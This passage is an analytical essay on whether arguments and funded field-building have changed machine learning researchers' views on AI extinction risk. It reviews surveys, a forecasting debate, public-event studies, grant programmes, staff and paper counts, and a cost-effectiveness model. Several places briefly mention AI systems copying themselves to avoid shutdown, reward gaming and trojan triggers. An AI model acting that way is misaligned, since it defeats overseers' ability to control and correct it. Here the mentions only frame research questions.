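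The ratings measure approval, which is different from persuasion. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause extinction, so a reader could enjoy them without encountering the disputed claim. Gates's talk is better evidence that researchers will listen to the argument itself, since most of it was about alignment and extinction and it still rated well. However, the participants probably knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them.

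Readers of these results disagreed about how to use them. Some favoured starting with uncontroversial technical material, so that researchers would work out the implications themselves and perhaps be readier for the argument about extinction a year later. Others worried about choosing arguments for how well they persuade, because the same method would spread a false belief just as efficiently. Changing the order or vocabulary of an argument seems harmless. But if researchers read only the uncontroversial part, their agreement with it does not show that they accept the conclusion.

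Marius Hobbhahn found similar preferences in person. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations he had as a master's and doctoral student at Tübingen, mostly with other doctoral students. They ranged from brief chats at a poster to invited talks. People were less likely to take him seriously if he began with human extinction, and more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how to find out what a neural network is doing internally. They tended to ignore blog posts but would read a paper, even an unreviewed one. Extinction was also an unpersuasive theme with the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme at mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children worked best.

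Hobbhahn was much less successful at changing what people worked on. Even those who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely did anything differently. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that other academics might not take safety research seriously. More of them wanted to describe their existing topic as safety research than to change it substantially, and Hobbhahn admits he felt the same temptation. This is another reason to be cautious about Gates's 15%, because a researcher who had only added a paragraph about safety to a grant application could fairly report a new action at work. Hobbhahn does know of people who entered the field because of conversations with him. He eventually stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers were worried, which he thought worked better.

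The two accounts differ on senior researchers. Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful. He suggested three reasons: their status depended on their current subject, they had seen earlier waves of hype collapse, and a doctoral student had little authority with them. In Gates's data, by contrast, researchers who thought the arguments invalid had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them may be due to chance.

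Both could be right, since a professor might respect the argument and still have little patience with a student who presents it. Gates also thought that established researchers had more developed views than younger people and needed a longer exchange. A test like Shah's depends on these established researchers because it covers only the best paid and most cited, and an outreach programme run mainly by students would probably reach them last.

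### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, paid 22 people to argue about AI risk for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics who, in an earlier tournament, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. To find them, the Institute first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project.

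*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes an unusually thorough effort in which AI risk sceptics and people concerned about the risk tried to persuade each other. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. The two groups then debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for the source of their disagreement. The organisers moderated about 35 of the calls. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind.

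| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast of catastrophe, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Participants who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Participants who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not move in a clear direction. The table leaves out one sceptic who raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The concerned participants' forecasts fell, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with the debate. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts said politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, one moved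 some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. At the end, participants listed the best arguments for both sides, and each group's summary of the other side's case closely matched what that side had written. The groups also agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

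Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this to more general differences in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of the species that had disappeared when a more intelligent one arrived, and gave theoretical arguments more weight. The case for AI risk is a theoretical argument with many steps, so hearing it again in more detail gives someone who distrusts such arguments little reason to change their mind.

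The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap between their forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

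Part of the reason is arithmetical. A consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If *p* is the current probability and *q* is the chance of later holding a probability of at least *r*, then

*q* × *r* ≤ *p*

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1% or more. This limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds on average, but they could still move a long way if something they thought very unlikely happened. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems would affect them more than theory would, as Shah had supposed of researchers in general. Another informative crux for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds, which fits the idea of a cascade.

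The result is weaker evidence about ML researchers than it first appears. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, a term the earlier tournament used for some specialists in other dangers as well as for AI researchers. The Institute also picked the sceptics because they had stayed below 1% through several months of discussion in the 2022 tournament. Many ML researchers have never had the discussion at all, and they may respond differently.

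The definition of catastrophe was also very strict, requiring human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Disempowerment, which AI Impacts included in its questions about extinction, would not count by itself. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, and one of them said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Some sceptics might well agree that nobody should build superintelligent AI until the safety problems are solved, which is all that Shah's third question requires.

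Scientists who disagree about other subjects do not often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had designed joint studies with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had new data from their studies to discuss, while the participants in the AI debate were mostly arguing about events that had not happened.

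### A lecture and a five-minute text

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk at Harvard University to about 180 people. He spoke for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Questions from the audience followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave immediately before and after the event.

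Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 stayed in the same broad range of probabilities, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The size of the shift depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
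|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people in the last row rated themselves expert in the arguments about AI risk, which is different from expertise in machine learning. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was around ten times that of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Nobody knows whether the shift lasted beyond the evening. Kestin and Soares, who had an obvious interest in the result, acknowledge that people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel some pressure to report more concern.

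Still, pressure to agree would presumably have affected everyone in the room, and those who already knew the subject hardly changed their estimates. They had not started with significantly higher estimates than the newcomers, so they had as much room to rise.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested a much smaller intervention on people who work in AI. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academic researchers. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

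Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and a third knew as little about the alignment problem. Respondents who knew more were less likely to dismiss the risk. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

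Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some scepticism better than disagreement does. The correlations are too weak to support much of that argument. The largest was 0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the idea that people can always turn AI off, and it accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem was barely related to concern at all. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field attended. They know the vocabulary and tend to be worried, and even a few such people can produce a correlation in a sample of this size. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it.

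Field's study also included a small randomised experiment, which tested more directly whether arguments change views. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three texts warned of dangers from advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, the control, was a *Wired* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers liked Russell's text best. Concern rose a little after the reading, but Field found no significant effect of any text.

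Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is nearly a full point on Field's five-point scale. Using each reader's earlier answers makes the comparison more precise, but the experiment still rules out little beyond a dramatic change in views from five minutes of reading. It could easily have missed an effect the size of the one at Harvard.

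### Are newcomers easier to persuade?

These studies suggest that argument persuades people who are new to the question but rarely those with settled views. The Harvard results and the debate between forecasters both fit this pattern well. Gates's interviews offer weaker support. There was a hint that people who had not heard of AI safety were more likely to report a lasting effect, but Gates thought it hard to tell. Neither researchers' expectations about AGI nor their initial sympathy with the arguments predicted whether they would report a lasting effect.

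The claim about newcomers is the better supported of the two. It also agrees with Shah's guess that the hard part is getting busy people's attention. But a new argument is clearly not enough to change people's views, because many of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety and still barely changed their answers. Five minutes of reading may be too little, or a text may be less persuasive than a person who can respond to objections.

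The claim about settled views rests on people who differ from the newcomers in more than one way. Those who knew the subject well at Harvard had probably met most of Soares's points before, since he was summarising a published book. If their views did not change, they may have been stubborn or may have learned nothing new. The sceptical forecasters did learn new things, but the Institute had chosen them because earlier arguments had not persuaded them. None of these studies gave people with firm views an argument they had never heard and compared them with others who did not hear it.

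Elsewhere, settled beliefs have proved easier to change than psychologists assumed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system. The system answered each person's own reasons with specific evidence, and belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Gates's conversations were similarly tailored to the listener, whereas a lecturer or essayist has to guess at the audience's objections. But the same method would probably work less well on a researcher who doubts AI risk, or on one who is too confident of it, because most of the facts that would settle a dispute about AGI lie in the future, while the facts about the Moon landings, for example, are already on record.

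Outreach that relies on people new to AI risk may also be running out of researchers to reach. In early 2022, 59% of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment. In Field's later sample, only a third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew no more than its name. The questions and samples differ, and Field's included people recruited for their interest in safety, but awareness very likely rose after ChatGPT. A researcher who hears the case for AI risk today is more likely to have already heard a version of it, perhaps a bad one. Gates's results may therefore overstate what the same hour of conversation would achieve now.

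### What a randomised trial would have to measure

A convincing trial would recruit a random sample of conference authors and offer all participants the same payment. It would then randomly assign each person to an hour's conversation about AI risk or an equally friendly hour about another research problem. Without the second conversation, a difference between the groups could reflect the attention and the money rather than what was said about AI risk. Separate interviewers, who did not know which conversation each person had had, would ask the follow-up questions.

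Those questions would need to record the direction and size of any change. Researchers could give a probability for loss of control before the conversation, a week later and a year later, and rank the danger against their other worries. Shah's test adds a measure of understanding. Each researcher would explain the main concerns without prompting, and judges would score the explanation without knowing who gave it. A trial that recorded only probabilities would miss people who come to understand the danger but don't raise their estimate of it.

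Actions would be the most useful outcome and the hardest to detect. Instead of asking researchers whether they had done anything new, the organisers could look for new papers or grant applications on safety, and have specialists judge whether each was a real change of direction or old work under a new label. The number of people required depends on how common such actions would be anyway. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

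*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who act in the control group and in the group that discusses AI risk. If the conversation raised the share from 5% to 15%, about 140 people in each group would be enough. If it raised the share only to 10%, the trial would need about 430 in each group, or nearly nine times as many researchers as Gates interviewed.

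Before the conversation, the organisers would also have to measure how much each researcher knew about the arguments and, separately, how firmly they held their views, since someone can be well informed but undecided, or quite sure after reading one hostile article. Comparing such people would show whether knowledge or conviction makes researchers hard to persuade. Because colleagues talk to each other, it would be safer to assign whole laboratories to one conversation or the other, although that would require a larger sample.

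A third group could spend an hour with an equally skilled interviewer who argued that fears of AI are exaggerated. If its members' concern fell by as much as the others' rose, most of the effect would come from talking to a well-prepared advocate, and a majority persuaded that way would be weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

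## What field-building programmes have cost and produced since 2015

Most donors who worry about AI risk have funded conferences, grants, prizes, courses and salaries rather than one-on-one conversations with researchers, which are slow. Such funding for mainstream academics began in 2015. It has helped create a specialism with its own employers and a visible share of conference papers, but there is much less evidence that it has changed other researchers' views.

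### The Puerto Rico conference and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute, a largely volunteer organisation founded in 2014, held a private conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what others had said (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Much of the programme was about economics and law. In one session, speakers including Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom discussed whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was science or fiction.

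The Puerto Rico meeting was small and fairly cheap. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants and puts conferences, mainly this one, at 5% of the year's $2.9 million in spending. That is about $145,000, or less than $2,000 per participant, excluding the organisers' unpaid time. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, funded the meeting.

An open letter followed, calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, including DeepMind's founders and the president of the AAAI, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. By the end of the year the letter had over 8,600 signatures, some from scientists in other fields.

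The signatures are weak evidence of concern about extinction. The research priorities published with the letter covered law, economics and computer security, and few engineers would object to their central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter's clearest effect was on Musk, who gave $10 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

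Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. The Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams and announced awards of about $7 million. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, and the grants itemised in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. Musk's donation covered at most $6 million of this round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the Institute would not have to reject good proposals (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

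The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. Thirty-two research projects shared about $4.8 million, averaging roughly $150,000 each. Russell received $342,727 for work on how machines could learn human values. Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, which ran its first survey of researchers the following year. Other teams studied autonomous weapons, the effects of AI on jobs, and software that can explain its decisions.

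When Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects after eighteen months, the teams had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The whole sum comes to about $160,000 per paper, though many teams still had half their time left. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the grants and then joined Open Philanthropy, thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and another nine promising enough to fund. Eight other grants had gone to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because he had not evaluated the projects in depth.

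The review also reported that Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers described their proposals as safety work but then did the research they would have done anyway. Hobbhahn noticed that doctoral students were tempted to do the same. To the extent that grant recipients relabel their work in this way, later counts of teams and papers overstate how much research has changed direction.

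The grants also reached too few of the researchers who would matter most. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, was under-represented among the winning projects. Open Philanthropy suspected that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn because the application was long and the sums were small. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers would have expected one graduate student to cost.

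Some indirect effects may have been larger. An official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell successfully argued for similar language in a call for proposals. A public agency's call can reach more researchers than a private grant round, but Open Philanthropy could not tell how much credit the grants deserved for this.

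### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that an ordinary ML researcher could work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that results from designing a system badly. They proposed five problems:

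- how to stop a system from causing damage as a side effect of its task
- how to prevent reward gaming
- how to supervise a system when checking everything it does would cost too much
- how to let it explore without doing anything disastrous
- how to make it behave sensibly in situations unlike those in its training

The paper came partly from the same circle. Two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico and held grants from the Institute, and Dario Amodei had been on the panel that reviewed applications. But the paper's style was new. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to connect the subject to real machine learning research. The same day, OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that developers were already building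 some of the paper's problems into OpenAI Gym, a set of standard tasks for training and comparing systems.

Shah cited the paper as one of his two examples of an idea that spread quickly. Its influence is hard to separate from other developments at the time. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in safety research from 2015, the year before the paper appeared. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning, which gave researchers more systems to be concerned about.

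The number of papers on AI risk would have risen even without field-building programmes. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so these figures slightly overstate the growth, but a subject that only kept its share of papers would still have had nearly ten times as many.

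Researchers' support for safety research rose sharply between 2016 and 2019. The rise fits the timing of the grants and the paper, but also that of deep learning's spread into products, so the surveys cannot show which was responsible.

It is easier to show that the format lasted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a later roadmap, again offered a short set of problems "ready for research". Schulman and Steinhardt worked on both it and the 2016 list. The format suits researchers' preferences, since Hobbhahn and Gates found that they would rather hear about a technical problem than about extinction. It also lets a researcher work on one of the problems for years without accepting, or even hearing, the argument for AI risk.

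### Money and staff

Later spending is harder to add up. *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of other people's estimates, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. The 2015 grants averaged a little over $2 million a year over three years, so the 2024 figure is about 50 times as large. This comparison exaggerates the growth because it leaves out other donors who were already supporting safety organisations in 2015. The 2024 total covers research and policy work as well as recruitment, but excludes companies' and governments' own safety spending.

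The same compilation puts the cost per career change at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme. It also reports that 37% of the 2022 participants in one introductory course went on to work full-time in AI safety. People usually apply for such courses because they are already considering the move, and without a comparison group nobody knows how many would have changed career anyway.

The most useful count of AI safety staff is by Stephen McAleese, who listed organisations and estimated the number of full-time equivalents at each. His earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical staff and 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

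McAleese guessed the staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. For earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had always had its present number of staff, so his estimates give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. If he overestimated the early numbers, the 21% annual growth rate is too low. The apparent doubling of technical staff between 2022 and 2025 implies growth of 26% a year, but some of that increase came from finding organisations he had missed before.

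The present total is probably also too low. It counts people at organisations known for safety work, so it misses many university researchers and several Chinese institutes. McAleese credited Google DeepMind with 30 people, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. McAleese also listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a researcher there estimated 18. Other figures are too high. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised the earlier figures and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

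Doubling the number of technical specialists to 600 would still leave them at less than 0.4% of the 165,226 authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues found. One commenter estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, so the specialists' share may also be falling.

### How many papers are about safety

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), the latest measurement of published research, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

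This narrow definition of safety includes aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems but excludes most work on bias, privacy and the reliability of ordinary software. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords instead and counted discrimination, offensive content and factual errors as safety topics. It found that about 9% of papers at leading conferences concerned safety in 2022 and about 12% in 2025. By this broader measure, safety was already a large subject before ChatGPT and has grown modestly since, whereas the narrowly defined field was tiny and has grown very fast.

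| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's headcount | about 1,100 FTEs (2025) | many academics, Chinese institutes, part-time contributors |
| Silva and Oduro's paper share | 6.4% (2025) | unpublished company work, blog posts, general reliability research |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard's paper share | about 12% (2025) | papers that use none of the chosen keywords |

Even the narrow count is weak evidence of concern about AI risk. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of safety papers were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or alignment training, all of which help make a product reliable and hard to abuse. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers over six years, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. The abstracts of 37% of safety papers described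 no harm. Someone could therefore review several safety papers a year without coming across an argument that AI might escape human control.

### The price of a research year

In July 2023 analysts working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a model that compared field-building programmes by the research they could be expected to produce. The unit was the quality-adjusted research year. As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines it, one QARY is a full-time year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, starting now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. That subject is the study of how to make systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Other kinds of researcher and research count for more or less. For each participant in a programme, the analysts calculate

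QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to 60 years

Here *s* is the weight for the person's job and *a* is their ability. The other terms can change over a career: *h* is the share of a full-time year spent on research, *r* the relevance of the subject, *p* productivity compared with its peak, *v* the present value of research done at time *t*, and *k* the chance that the person still works in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

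In the analysts' first, simple example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 average research scientists who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Afterwards, the relevance of each person's work is 0.01 for 60 years, as if they gave 1% of their time to adversarial robustness. Each scientist produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme produces 100 × 0.6 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

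The example ignores the full model's discount on later work. The model treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, on the grounds that people who enter a young subfield early can shape how it grows. At that rate, the example's 60 QARYs, produced steadily over 60 years, are worth about 4.5 QARYs today.

With all the adjustments included, the results for real and hypothetical programmes were:

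| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
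| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Trojans are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The analysts estimated that the social was about 75 times as cost-effective as the prize, mainly because it cost about $15 per participant, while the prize cost about $300. The social's participants also received more weight on average, because the analysts gave a professor ten times the weight of a scientist and an engineer a tenth, and the prize attracted many engineers. They did not recommend spending everything on socials, because extra spending would soon stop attracting more people.

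The Center was partly judging its own work, though not always favourably, since it had run the summer course near the bottom of the table.

### Judged, not observed

Nobody measured whether the participants changed what they worked on. The analysts asked people who knew the programmes to estimate what participants had studied before and would study afterwards, then multiplied the answers by the Center's own ratings of each subject's relevance. For the prize, they assumed that entrants would move 2% of their research towards trojans. This raised the average relevance of the entrants' work from 5.05 to 5.15, and the estimated long-term benefit depends on that small difference.

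The ratings matter just as much. The analysts also considered a hypothetical prize that cost $15,000 less and covered methods for keeping AI systems from seeking power. The Center rated that subject ten times as relevant as trojans, and the estimated benefit rose from 26 QARYs to 490. Someone who thought the two subjects equally relevant would prefer the hypothetical prize only for its lower cost. The analysts acknowledged that two plausible sets of views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

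One commenter calculated from the published code that the social raised the relevance of attendees' research by about 25%, or roughly half a QARY per person, and found this surprising for a single event. It seems even more surprising because the analysts had tried to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. By comparison, Gates spent up to an hour with each researcher, and only 15% later reported any new action at work.

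When a commenter on another forum asked where such numbers came from, the analysts described the process and agreed that it was "far from perfect". They said they would have preferred to survey participants before and after, and that they were offering a framework for thinking about the programmes, not confident conclusions. They also argued that the ranking did not depend much on the assumed changes in research, because those differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. The commenter objected that the ranking would change if a workshop persuaded 100 times as many people as a social, and that the claim of similar effects was itself a guess.

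The commenter has the stronger argument. The social ranks ahead of the workshop by a factor of about nine, so the order would reverse if the workshop's effect on each person's direction, relative to the social's, were a little over nine times what the analysts assumed. A day of talks and an informal gathering could easily differ by that much.

Readers also questioned the baselines, because it seemed odd that paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. The analysts replied that they had assumed someone ten times as able as the average researcher, working on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 years before small deductions. The doctoral student scored far lower because students count for a tenth of a scientist and are less productive early in their careers. However, a later reader looked for the assumption of tenfold ability in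 the public code and could not find it.

The model can help check whether a programme is extravagantly expensive for the number of people it reaches, but it cannot show that the programme changed anyone's research. The analysts themselves suggested that it would be better to compare participants' publications before and after a programme with those of similar researchers who did not take part.

### Does the money manufacture consensus?

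Some critics object to field building itself. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Silva and Oduro summarise, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" held together by shared beliefs about catastrophe, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. It developed mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and sense of which harms count as catastrophic. A small group of donors can then make its own concern look like the conclusion of a whole field. The donors pay for conferences, papers and prizes, which their allies cite as proof that mainstream researchers now share the concern.

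The Future of Life Institute's annual report celebrated 2015 as the year the "beneficial AI movement" went mainstream, and included the Institute's own conference, letter and grants among its evidence. Russell, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman helped to organise the conference and then received grants. More recently, 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the regular appearance of safety research at conferences such as NeurIPS as part of its evidence that field building works, but donors paid for some of that research.

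Defenders can reply that all research follows money. Companies and public agencies steer ML far more than safety donors do, yet people don't conclude that researchers disbelieve in the projects those funders support. Competitive review for the 2015 grants also rejected about seven in eight applicants. Most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had never received money for safety work, and the organisation paid respondents the same whatever they said. Grants are therefore unlikely to have bought their answers, although AI Impacts itself started with one of the 2015 grants.

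The critics are right that headcounts, paper counts and open letters are poor measures of what a field believes, because they increase with funding. But a subsidised paper can still be correct, and the criticism does not show that the researchers involved were insincere or that the danger is imaginary.

A milder objection is that rapid growth lowers quality. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay from November 2025, answers that funders and advanced training programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, and can slow growth by giving fewer grants. That would help with weak applicants but would do less about Open Philanthropy's concern, which was able researchers who have learned to describe existing work as safety research.

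### Recruiting for the other side

People who take AI risk seriously also worry that outreach will speed up AI development. The argument for AI risk begins with the claim that machines could soon do almost everything people can. Some listeners will accept that claim and decide that they want to build such machines, or that they should build them before someone less careful does.

The guest list from Puerto Rico gives some support to this worry. Musk and the deep learning researcher Ilya Sutskever attended in January 2015, and both helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" with others, later helped found Anthropic. Both companies now build some of the world's most capable AI systems. Their founders cited safety as a reason for starting them, so concern about AI risk does not reliably keep people from building advanced AI.

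The usual answer is that these people were among the most capable in the field and would probably have built powerful systems anyway. Hassabis and his co-founders had started DeepMind five years before the conference. On this view, outreach affects how carefully such people work more than whether they build powerful systems. Companies with worried founders may also employ safety staff that other companies would not. McAleese counted 40 safety staff at Anthropic, more than at almost any other organisation on his technical list.

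Nobody has tracked how many participants in safety programmes go on to make AI more capable, so the number of people each effect involves is unknown. The Center's model would probably leave them out too. In its published examples, research of no use to safety has a relevance of zero, so a participant who speeds up dangerous work doesn't reduce the programme's estimated benefit. If such work had a negative weight, a few very productive people could cancel out the benefit of a large programme. The risk is probably greatest for programmes that recruit talented students before they have chosen a career. It is smaller for events aimed at established researchers, who are already advancing the technology.

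### Specialists and everyone else

Growth in the number of specialists does not seem to have coincided with a change in other researchers' views. Support for safety research rose mostly before 2020, when McAleese's count of specialists was growing slowly, and barely moved between 2022 and 2023, when organisations were multiplying. The median chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, before most of the spending.

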